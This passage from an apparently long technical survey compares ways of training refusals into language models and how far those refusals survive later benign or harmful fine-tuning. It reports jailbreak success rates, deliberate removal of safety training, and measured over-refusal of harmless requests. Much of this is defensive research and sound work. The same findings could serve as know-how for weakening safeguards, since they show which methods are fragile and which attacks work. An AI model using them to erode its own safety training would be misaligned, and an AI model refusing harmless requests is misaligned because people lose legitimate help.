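| None added | 40.05% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 18.30% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| SFT, all weights | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| SFT, all weights, with ordinary data | 16.25% | 68.8 | 61.4 | 15.30% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| SFT, LoRA | 7.80% | 69.5 | 70.2 | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| DPO, all weights | 15.95% | 70.0 | 66.4 | 6.45% | 11.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, all weights, with ordinary data | 29.95% | 70.5 | 69.2 | 21.15% | 55.0 | 47.4 |
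| DPO, LoRA | 29.40% | 70.2 | 71.6 | 11.15% | 54.4 | 46.2 |

Judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone, full training did better than LoRA. With the same safety data and no ordinary examples, it had a lower ASR under both SFT and DPO, and the advantage also appeared on Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

But Llama scored only 9.3 on MMLU after full SFT. Guessing among the four options would earn about 25, so the model can't have been answering most of the questions. The test gives credit only when an answer begins with the correct letter, and the researchers read the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. After full DPO, Llama scored 11.8 on MMLU but did as well in mathematics as before, so it had probably not lost its knowledge in general. Mistral fared worse. Full DPO cut its ASR from 56.70% to 0.05%, which would make it one of the safest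 models by that measure alone, but its MMLU score fell to 0.2 and its conversation rating dropped from 6.55 out of 10 to 2.04.

Adding ordinary data restored most of the lost MMLU performance but removed much of the safety gain. Llama trained using full DPO with ordinary data was slightly less safe than Llama with no extra training. Among the models that kept their abilities, those trained using SFT through LoRA resisted jailbreaks best. For both Qwen and Llama, this method scored higher than full SFT with ordinary data on both safety and mathematics. It also cost less and needed less data, which is encouraging for small teams.

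One reason for caution is that the study didn't measure how often the LoRA models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary benchmarks contain few of those. Another is that safety training is rarely done all at once in practice. When the study added the 15 attack types in three rounds, SFT through LoRA brought Qwen's ASR down to 14.55%, nearly twice the 7.80% it reached when trained on them all together. Full DPO did worse over the same three rounds, at 21.35%, but the two methods differ in both their loss and their use of LoRA.

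### Rank-1 refusals in reasoning models

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) took three reasoning models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and used SFT on harmful requests paired with refusals. Rank-1 LoRA, applied only to the MLP layers, made the models about as safe as full training did, though for a 4096 by 4096 matrix it trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The models trained with LoRA kept nearly all their ability in mathematics, science and coding, while full training reduced those abilities. Full training also changed most layers of the largest model in dozens of directions, far more than refusing seems to require.

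Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks because they consider them a job for other defenses. Their result therefore covers only plainly worded requests, and success on those doesn't reliably show how a model will handle jailbreaks. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline trained on direct refusals. In a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, this training cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a standard set of forbidden requests, from 54.0% to 0.6%. On WildJailbreak, the rate fell only from 49.7% to 32.6%. The model also refused half the XSTest questions that are harmless but may look unsafe, such as where to buy a can of Coke.

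The two LoRA studies also disagree about ordinary chat models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA lost its advantage in these models. Their theory is that a low-rank update works best when the new behavior is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex, and they think following instructions is less complex than reasoning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found a clear advantage in chat models. The two studies used different refusal data, which might explain the disagreement. They disagree mainly about what LoRA preserves, not about whether it can teach refusals.

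### Imitation against preference training

Changing the training loss produces larger differences than using LoRA does, but the differences are harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues, whose patching experiments compared SFT, SFT with reasoning, and ORPO, also tested their models on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and 420 StrongREJECT prompts. Some were asked plainly and others were disguised, for example as role play or in a simple cipher. The researchers measured over-refusal with XSTest.

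| Model and test | Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT ASR | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak ASR | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless questions refused | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, StrongREJECT ASR | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildJailbreak ASR | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
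| Gemma-2-9B, harmless questions refused | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrongREJECT ASR | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak ASR | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmless questions refused | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate throughout, though its lead with Qwen on StrongREJECT was within the margin of error. Reasoning helped a lot on StrongREJECT but very little on WildJailbreak, so either benchmark alone would have given a misleading picture of its effect.

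ORPO's lead is hard to attribute to the method itself, because Nguyen and colleagues trained the ORPO models only on safety prompts but used four ordinary instructions for every safety prompt in SFT. In the Qwen experiments above, three ordinary examples for every safety example raised the ASR of full SFT from 0.05% to 16.25%. But a model trained only on safety data should refuse more harmless questions, and ORPO refused fewer than SFT in all three models. So the data mix probably explains much of the gap in ASR but not the difference in refusals.

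### PPO and DPO trained on the same preferences

None of these experiments includes full RLHF. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) report the broadest comparison that does in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, presented at a student workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They first trained LLaMA-7B to follow ordinary instructions, then trained copies of it with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, an offline method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer instead of pairs of answers. The training data combined general preferences with nearly 11,000 safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

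The test questions were new ones from PKU-SafeRLHF and harmful ones from the BeaverTails and DataAdvisor datasets. A larger Llama model judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of the harmful ones. The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
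| Best of 16 SFT answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |

All four trained models look reasonably safe on questions like those in training, but they differ more on the other two datasets. ORPO and KTO answered roughly a third or more of the harmful DataAdvisor questions, while DPO and PPO answered almost none. On BeaverTails, DPO gave about 77 harmful answers to 700 questions and PPO gave about 125, so these results don't suggest that DPO is a poor substitute for PPO.

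That doesn't show that DPO is better than PPO. Janiak and colleagues set PPO's KL penalty to keep the policy fairly close to its starting point, because false refusals rose steeply when it moved further, and this may have made PPO less safe. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Every preference-trained model refused about 5% or less of the ordinary instructions used to measure false refusals, but those instructions seldom sound dangerous.

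The row for best-of-16 sampling helps explain PPO's results. Even when PPO's reward model was used to select the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the selected answer was harmful for 73.9% of DataAdvisor questions. PPO used the same reward model, and its rate was 2.0%. Best-of-16 sampling can only select from the answers the SFT model writes, and those were seldom safe. PPO changes what the model writes, so refusals that were rare at the start become common.

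A rerun on Qwen2 weakens the case for DPO. The DPO-trained model answered 42.4% of the BeaverTails questions and 42.1% of the DataAdvisor ones, while the KTO-trained model answered 16.9% and 15.8%. The rerun didn't include PPO, so we can't tell whether PPO would also have done worse on Qwen2 or would have done much better than DPO.

### How DPO's gap to PPO closed in 2024

PPO's reputation for safety comes partly from an older experiment by Xu and colleagues, who also gave the counterexample about answers missing from the data. They ran PPO and DPO on the SafeRLHF dataset, starting from Llama 2 7B. At first, 99.5% of PPO's answers were safe, compared with 55.4% of DPO's. They then investigated why DPO did worse. In the table, helpfulness is relative to Beaver, the Safe RLHF model, and higher is better.

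| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs where both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
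| PPO from the SFT model | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Most of DPO's deficit came from its starting model and its data. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, one is still marked as preferred, and DPO makes it more likely relative to the other. PPO still worked with the same flawed data and poor starting model. That is an advantage for a team that can't inspect its data closely, but it isn't evidence that DPO must produce weaker refusals.

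PPO remained more helpful than DPO, and no version of DPO was both as safe as PPO and nearly as helpful. The version that matched PPO on safety lost some of DPO's computational savings, because it had to generate new answers and rank them with a reward model. The safety scores may also be biased toward this version and PPO, because the judge was a learned model of harmfulness from the Safe RLHF project and both methods optimize against a learned model of similar preferences.

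DPO probably did so much better in the 2026 comparison because Janiak and colleagues kept only safety examples with one safe and one unsafe answer. The resulting data is close to the cleaned data that brought Xu and colleagues' DPO to 95.8%. A small team can do this filtering in an afternoon if its dataset labels each answer as safe or unsafe.

### Why the rankings disagree

SFT beat DPO in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, DPO beat ORPO in tests by Janiak and colleagues, and ORPO beat SFT in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. These results form a cycle, so at least one must reflect something other than the loss function.

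An obvious possible explanation for the first result is that the DPO models had too little training. Full SFT made three passes through the data and full DPO only one, at the same learning rate, and DPO changed the weights much less. Janiak and colleagues gave DPO five passes. They also began with a model that had no safety training, whereas the starting models here were chat models that already refused many requests.

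ORPO can't stand in for DPO either, because DPO lacks ORPO's imitation term and can reduce its loss without making refusals any more likely. With that term, ORPO should behave like SFT with something extra, so its success against SFT is weak evidence of how DPO would have done. Janiak and colleagues also blame the imitation term for ORPO's poor results on unfamiliar questions. They may be right, but they didn't test this by removing the term.

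The content of the training answers can matter more than the loss function. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) used SFT to train a model to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. The model resisted most jailbreaks better than STAIR-DPO, a model trained with DPO to reason about safety, but STAIR-DPO did better on plain requests and against one automated attack. The SFT model handled 95% of harmless queries properly, while STAIR-DPO rejected many of them. ORPO also performed well in *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), but the models there were learning tasks such as mathematics, so the result is about later fine-tuning.

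### Online training without a critic

PPO has become rare in safety studies from 2025 and 2026. These studies more often use online methods without a critic, which are the closest methods to full RLHF in recent work.

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared SFT with one such method, REINFORCE++, on the STAR-1 safety dataset. SFT raised the safety score of a DeepSeek-derived model by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 by only 0.02. DeepSeek-R1 had written the example answers, and the researchers think they suited a model that already wrote in that style. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on another model's example answers, and the researchers report that it produced larger and more consistent safety gains, without the loss in reasoning that SFT often caused. Their tests used harmful questions rather than elaborate jailbreaks, and one test only counted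 refusals, so a model could score well on it by refusing everything.

The results for GRPO are less favorable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared it with several kinds of SFT on four reasoning models. Each cell below gives ASR on WildJailbreak, followed by the share of harmless XSTest questions the model refused.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
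| None added | 43.0% / 0.8% | 38.4% / 0.4% | 53.2% / 1.2% | 49.7% / 0.4% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 35.2% / 6.8% | 29.3% / 6.8% | 48.8% / 2.4% | 17.6% / 12.0% |
| GRPO | 34.5% / 0.8% | 30.1% / 2.0% | 36.5% / 6.4% | 12.4% / 25.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.5% / 2.8% | 7.4% / 1.2% | 35.4% / 0.4% | 21.2% / 1.6% |
| Beacon | 2.4% / 1.2% | 2.0% / 1.2% | 16.8% / 0.4% | 3.1% / 0.4% |

GRPO did about as well as SFT on the Qwen models and better on the DeepSeek ones, where it also refused more harmless questions. On Qwen, it did much worse than *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains a model on its own safe answers. That fits the evidence on forgetting, where training on fresh answers from the model gave much of the benefit of reinforcement learning with less compute.

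The trouble with GRPO is easy to see from its formula. A group of answers teaches the model something about safety only if some are safe and others unsafe. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers is mixed is

$$P_{\mathrm{mix}}=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

If each answer has a probability $p=0.5$ of being safe, nearly every group of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers. At $p=0.01$, fewer than 8% of groups do, and almost all the rest are entirely unsafe. Every answer in an entirely unsafe group gets the same score, so the advantages are zero. In a preliminary experiment, half the groups were entirely unsafe. If training also rewards variety, as some versions of GRPO do, the model can drift toward more varied harmful answers.

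A critic would help only a little. PPO could at first make harmful answers less likely when they score below the critic's prediction, but it still can't reinforce a refusal that the model never writes. Online training may therefore miss such refusals, which is the reverse of DPO's coverage problem. This approach does worst on jailbreaks that work nearly every time, whereas a dataset can supply the missing refusal directly.

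Beacon, Chen, Zhang and colleagues' method, does this by adding imitation of safe example answers to GRPO. It also changes the rewards and discards less informative answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the examples alone. Plain GRPO was the baseline, so it may not have been tuned as carefully. Still, the results support teaching refusals by imitation first, whichever method comes afterwards.

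### Known prompts and determined attackers

Almost all these tests use fixed lists of prompts, and some lists have become too easy. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that nearly all its safety-trained models scored well on two standard lists, so the lists hardly distinguished between them. When it switched to prefilling attacks, ordinary supervised fine-tuning weakened more than the alternative it was testing. Two methods with attack success rates near zero on a familiar benchmark may therefore differ more in robustness than they appear to.

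A fixed list of jailbreak prompts also isn't adapted to the model being tested. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* names this as a limitation, since real attackers keep revising their prompts until something works. Models trained the same way can fail on different jailbreaks, so a search aimed at one model may find failures that a fixed list misses.

For jailbreak prompts not adapted to the target model, the choice of training data, the number of passes over it and the starting model seem to matter at least as much as whether a team uses LoRA or DPO. LoRA has held up well against jailbreaks, but only in comparison with full SFT and full DPO. Neither Janiak and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues used jailbreaks, so the evidence that DPO can match PPO covers only openly harmful questions.

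## Controlled tests of how well installed safety survives further fine-tuning

The most direct evidence on durability comes from experiments that install safety in several copies of a model, give every copy the same further training, and compare the attack success rate (ASR) before and after. Few studies do this, and they mostly test SFT and DPO.

### A hundred harmless examples

The most detailed of these experiments is in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The researchers started with two released chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made two safer versions of each with SFT, one trained on 256 harmful requests and the other on about 10,000, all paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. They also made a version of Llama with DPO on safety preferences. Then they trained all the weights of each model on harmless instructions from Alpaca or Dolly. The shortest run made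 five passes through 100 examples, a total of 25 updates.

The table shows ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of prohibited requests that Qi and colleagues compiled.

| Model | Before | 100 Alpaca examples | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 66.9% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 64.5% |
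| Llama, DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% | – |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 67.8% |

Every version with added safety training refused all the requests at first. After 100 harmless examples, each answered more than half of them.

Training on 5,000 examples did little further damage to safety but badly damaged the models in other ways. The three Llama models without added DPO scored 28 to 31 on MMLU afterwards, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Even 100 examples cut the released Llama's score from 68.6 to 55.0. A careful customer would probably train more gently, so the table is more a test of safety under harsh training than a forecast of what such a customer would see.

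Choosing the harmless data carefully helped only somewhat. Earlier researchers had attributed the safety loss to a minority of harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety. The team used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least, but ASR still rose above 52% in all three Llama versions tested.

### What the DPO result can be compared with

DPO's 67.0% falls between the results for the two Llama versions with added SFT, so these results don't suggest that DPO refusals are lost faster than SFT refusals. The comparison is loose because the paper doesn't give the number of preference pairs, and DPO ran for fewer passes than SFT at one-twentieth of the learning rate. The results also vary a little from run to run. Elsewhere the paper gives 76.2%, 83.0% and 63.4% for Llama models trained on 100 random Alpaca examples, which differ from the figures above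 by up to four points.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a study of model weights, also found nothing unusual about DPO. It argues that safety is entangled with a model's other abilities, and repeating the analysis on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained for the study with DPO on 10,000 safety examples, showed the same pattern.

None of the rows represents full RLHF. Meta itself used SFT and DPO to post-train Llama 3.1, so even the released Llama is partly a DPO model. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test PPO and that other alignment methods may resist benign fine-tuning better or worse. They measured how much more durable safety becomes when a team adds cheap safety training to a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

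The gain was small and depended on the amount of data. In all four comparisons, models with 256 added safety examples ended up less safe than the released models. Models with 10,000 were safer than those with 256 in all four, and safer than the released models in three. On StrongREJECT, the released Llama refused 44.8% of harmful requests, and adding 10,000 safety examples raised this to 90.5%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then lowered it to 47.0%.

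Ji and colleagues found the opposite effect of data volume. Their models with more safety training lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. They started from base models and used deliberately unsafe data for the later training, and either difference might explain the disagreement. More refusal data may therefore make refusals last longer in some settings but not in others.

### Why the refusals stop

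*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that the model still recognizes what it should refuse, but its late layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal, a step the paper calls "routing."

They first measured curvature, using the same kind of Fisher matrix as Springer and colleagues. Added safety training reduced the largest curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this curvature rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last MLP, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions.

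Part of this rise in curvature may just reflect that the model stopped refusing. The researchers calculated curvature from the gradients of refusal texts. If a model assigns probability $p$ to the next word of a refusal, the gradient with respect to that word's score is $1-p$, and the curvature depends on the square of the gradient. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore cuts the curvature by a factor of 100, even if the network's organization hasn't changed. This wouldn't explain why the rise was confined to the last layers while the middle ones kept getting flatter, so the location of the rise may still be informative.

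Next, they decoded the signals inside the network as if each layer were the last one, a technique known as the logit lens. At every layer they calculated a margin:

$$m=\max_{t\in\mathcal{R}}z_t-\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}}z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of words typical of refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set typical of compliance. A positive margin means that refusal words score higher than compliance words. In the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, the margin became positive near the output. After training on harmless data, the scores of refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but those of compliance words rose earlier and reached higher values, so the margin never became positive.

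To test for causation, the researchers used activation patching. They took the signal from which the safe model computes its first token and copied it into the retrained model, one layer at a time. They then calculated how much of the gap in refusal margin this closed:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{retrained}}}{m_{\text{safe}}-m_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Copying the safe model's signal at the last layer into the retrained model closed 96.9% of the gap. Copying in the reverse direction made the safe model's margin negative.

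The design almost guarantees that number. After the last layer, the model only normalizes the signal and compares it with its vocabulary, so copying the safe model's signal at that point reproduces nearly all of that model's output, whichever layers produced the difference. The smaller effect of copying at earlier layers is more useful evidence, and it does suggest that late layers matter.

The evidence that recognition survives is stronger, because the probes that Cao and colleagues used on other models point the same way.

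### Ten examples to repair the damage

If the model still recognizes harmful requests, restoring its refusals should take little training, and it did. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0% in both model families. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Most scores on general tests held steady. The main exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where the fully retrained models that had 10,000 original safety examples lost another 11 to 13 points during the repair.

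The researchers also tried beginning each answer with an apology, without any retraining. This cut ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. They take this as a sign that the safety training is still there. But Qi and colleagues showed that an opening refusal also works on base models that never had safety training, so the result is weak evidence that any of the safety training survived.

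The ten-example repair also lacks a comparison with a model that never learned to refuse, so we can't tell whether those examples restored old refusals or quickly taught new ones. The paper doesn't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so the 0% could partly reflect over-refusal.

The repair is useful to a team that fine-tunes its own model, whatever the explanation, and training on a few dozen safety examples at the end takes very little compute. The repair offers no protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals.

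### Final safety and safety lost

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared DPO with three steering methods. Two add a fixed vector to the model's activations. The third, called flow, uses a small network to move activations typical of unsafe answers toward those typical of safe ones.

All the methods used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and DPO used rank-16 LoRA, so this is the cheap recipe that a small team would use. The researchers then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 20,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They measured ASR with role-play jailbreaks and with jailbreaks that instruct the model not to refuse. The table averages ASR over both kinds of jailbreak and three chat models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

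| Method | ASR before | ASR after | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 35.0% | 56.5% | 21.5 |
| Fixed vector from average activations | 34.9% | 56.9% | 22.0 |
| Fixed vector from a probe | 34.9% | 56.3% | 21.4 |
| Flow steering | 25.3% | 48.0% | 22.7 |
| DPO | 2.2% | 29.3% | 27.1 |

DPO had the lowest ASR both before and after the harmless training, and also the largest increase. Steering with the probe's vector had the smallest increase, but this doesn't show that the method is durable, because it had added almost no safety that the training could remove.

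The models with no added safety training also lost 21.5 points, because the harmless data eroded the refusals that Meta and Alibaba had trained into them. DPO's increase probably includes some of that loss. One way to allow for it is to compare each method with the untreated model at both points:

$$\text{share of lead kept}=\frac{A_0'-A_m'}{A_0-A_m}$$

$A_m$ and $A_m'$ are the ASR of a model with safety method $m$ before and after the later training, and $A_0$ and $A_0'$ are those of the untreated model. DPO's ASR was 32.7 points below that of the untreated models before the later training and 27.2 points below it afterward, so DPO kept 83% of its lead. Looking only at the 27-point increase in DPO's ASR would make this result seem much worse.

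The comparison also depends on whether the increase in ASR is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Against jailbreaks that discourage refusals, DPO's ASR rose by 13 points and flow steering's by 16, which makes DPO look more durable. But DPO's rate grew almost ninefold, from 1.7% to 14.9%, while flow steering's less than doubled. A method that starts near zero will usually look fragile when the increase is measured as a ratio.

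The averages also hide large differences between the three models.

| Model | None added: before | None added: after | DPO: before | DPO: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.1% | 68.4% | 0.8% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.2% | 37.6% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.5% | 63.3% | 5.8% | 50.0% |

After further fine-tuning, the DPO-trained Llama model lost less safety than the untreated one, so its advantage grew. In the larger Qwen model, the attack success rate against the DPO-trained version rose to 50%, mostly because the role-play jailbreak now succeeded on 87% of requests. That jailbreak succeeded even more often against the untreated version, on 96% of requests.

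Some of the refusals that the smallest model lost were unnecessary. DPO had made it refuse 69% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, and further training reduced this to 32%. Counting only harmful answers would treat the entire drop in refusals as damage.

A method's initial safety can also be a poor guide to how well that safety survives further training. Guan and colleagues tried flow steering at two different layers of Llama. Against the role-play jailbreak, the initial ASR was 7.7% with steering at layer 8 and 15.3% at layer 16. After harmless training, it rose to 71.2% for layer 8 but fell to 9.9% for layer 16. Most of these results come from one training run per model, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

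### Why two tests of the same model disagree

Both studies applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B and then trained it on Alpaca. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the DPO version went from refusing every harmful request to answering 67% of them after 100 examples. Guan and colleagues used 20,000 examples, and their DPO version answered only 1.9% of harmful requests asked plainly, up from 1.0%.

The different test questions and judges can hardly explain such a gap. A more likely reason is that the first study updated every weight, while Guan and colleagues used LoRA. The first study found much smaller safety losses after 100 examples when it used LoRA for the later training.

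A durability score therefore depends on both the model and the kind of further training it received. A result such as "Llama with DPO answers 67% of harmful requests after fine-tuning" can't be compared with a PPO result from a study that fine-tuned differently.

### Deliberate removal with harmful data

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of whether harmful fine-tuning removes a narrow safety change more easily than a broad one.

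HARC is based on the finding that a chat model represents harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in its activations. A jailbreak can succeed by suppressing one or both. HARC uses LoRA to train the model so that both directions become active together on harmful text, while a KL penalty keeps its behavior on harmless text close to the original. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average harm score across four jailbreaks from 0.43 to 0.09 (on a 0-to-1 scale) and false refusals on XSTest from 10.9% to 3.5%. DPO reached a slightly lower harm score, 0.07, but refused 48.8% of XSTest's harmless questions.

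The researchers then trained the protected models on harmful examples and tested them every 20 steps. The HARC model returned to the original model's behavior after about 160 examples, roughly the same as with ordinary SFT. Circuit breakers, a method that pushes a model's internal signals for harmful content away from their usual values, kept some protection in place until about 400 examples.

Chua and colleagues blame HARC's narrowness. It changes only a small part of the model's activations, so an attacker needs to disturb only that part. This matches the earlier prediction that safety updates that avoid a model's main directions are easy to reverse on purpose.

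This explanation doesn't account for ordinary SFT, which failed just as quickly even though nothing in SFT confines the change to a few directions. SFT also raised false refusals to 23.9%, which suggests that it had broader effects. Narrow changes may be one cause of removable refusals, but they can't be the only one.

A third defense, RepBend, never failed in this test. But it already refused 87.8% of harmless XSTest questions before the attack, so its apparent durability comes mostly from refusing nearly everything.

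The test covers only one model and does not include DPO. HARC and circuit breakers both used LoRA, yet one lasted about two and a half times as long as the other. This is one piece of evidence that the training objective can make a large difference to durability, whatever effect LoRA has.

### Removing the same model's safety five times

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* comes closer to testing how well safety from a cheap preference method survives further fine-tuning. The researchers used ORPO to remove Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, restored them with ORPO on safety preferences, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. The first round removed refusals that came from Meta's training, and later rounds removed those that ORPO had restored.

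The unsafety score after each attack drifted downward over the rounds. If ORPO's refusals were much more fragile than Meta's, the later attacks should have done more damage. The score after each repair drifted upward, so both attacks and repairs changed the model less as the rounds went on.

This is mildly reassuring about ORPO, but the rounds are not independent tests. Each attack reused the same data on a model that had already been through several rounds of training, and the model's general abilities declined slightly over the rounds. The repaired model may also have kept some of Meta's original safety training. DPO generally restored refusals better than ORPO did, but the researchers did not attack the DPO-repaired models again. They left out full RLHF because of its cost.

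### The comparison that these studies leave open

These studies show that safety installed with cheaper methods can be fragile, and that refusals from DPO survive further training about as well as those from SFT. They can't show whether refusals from full RLHF would have lasted longer, because none of them compares equally strong refusals from DPO and PPO, or from LoRA and full-parameter training, after the same further training.

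Janiak and colleagues have already done half of the DPO and PPO experiment. They trained copies of one model with each method on the same preferences, and the two scored almost the same on one set of unfamiliar harmful questions. Fine-tuning both models on the same harmless data and testing them again would take little extra work and provide the first direct comparison of how well each method's safety survives further fine-tuning.

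Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, show that a wider comparison is feasible. They trained three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods, including PPO, DPO, GRPO and ORPO, all through rank-16 LoRA. They used general preference data instead of safety data and studied how the models' internals changed. In Llama and Qwen, DPO made it harder to tell preferred from rejected answers with probes, while PPO barely changed this. It is unknown whether this difference has any bearing on durability. ORPO also cut Llama's conversation score from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, and a durability test would have to rule out this kind of damage.

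A full version of the experiment would need four copies of one base model, after the same SFT on ordinary instructions:

| | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | full RLHF | PPO with LoRA |
| DPO | DPO on all weights | the usual low-cost recipe |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of the training method, and comparing the columns would show the effect of LoRA. A fifth copy with no safety training would show how much the later fine-tuning changes a model that has no installed refusals.

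All four should learn from the same preference pairs, because the choice of pairs matters a good deal. Guan and colleagues found that DPO on 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer, reduced the smallest Qwen model's attack success rate to 0.3%, while 63,094 unfiltered pairs reduced it only to 9.9%.

The copies should also start at the same nonzero ASR. The Llama versions with 256 and 10,000 safety examples both scored 0% and then ended up 26 points apart, so models that score zero can differ greatly in how close they are to complying. Stopping each method when its ASR on a hard set of jailbreaks reaches, say, 10% would match them better. The copies should also have similar false refusal rates.

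Each copy would then go through the same three kinds of further training: fine-tuning all the weights on harmless data, fine-tuning with LoRA on harmless data, and fine-tuning on harmful data. For the harmful data, the number of examples needed to reach a fixed attack success rate (ASR) is a better measure than the final ASR, because most models end up near the same ceiling.

Repeated runs would be the main expense. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points between two methods, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

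$$n\approx16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs per method, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $s$ is 10 points, detecting a 20-point difference takes 4 runs of each method, and detecting a 10-point difference takes 16. These have to include fresh runs of the safety training itself, since repeating only the later fine-tuning would reveal how durable one particular PPO model is, and another PPO run might turn out differently.

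PPO on a 1-billion-parameter model needs about 36 GB of memory before activations, which fits on one 80 GB GPU. A small group could therefore run the whole experiment, though it would still have to check whether the results hold for larger models.

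## How the method of later fine-tuning affects the loss of safety

Small teams can install refusals with methods such as LoRA and DPO, and customers can use the same methods to adapt a finished model. The two uses are easy to confuse because papers describe both in the same words. A claim that LoRA compromises safety usually means that fine-tuning a released chat model through LoRA weakened its refusals, as in Lermen and colleagues' work on Llama 2-Chat. Such a result concerns the durability of the developer's training, not of refusals learned through LoRA. The same confusion can make cheap methods look better than they are. Refusals that mostly survive LoRA fine-tuning are not evidence that refusals installed through LoRA will last. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who used LoRA to install refusals, explicitly warn readers not to confuse their work with fine-tuning a model that is already safe.

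### The same models fine-tuned through LoRA

For *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the researchers also fine-tuned their Llama and Qwen models on Alpaca in two gentler ways than ordinary full training. One was LoRA at rank 32. The other, adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), still trains all the weights but favors solutions that tolerate small changes to them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

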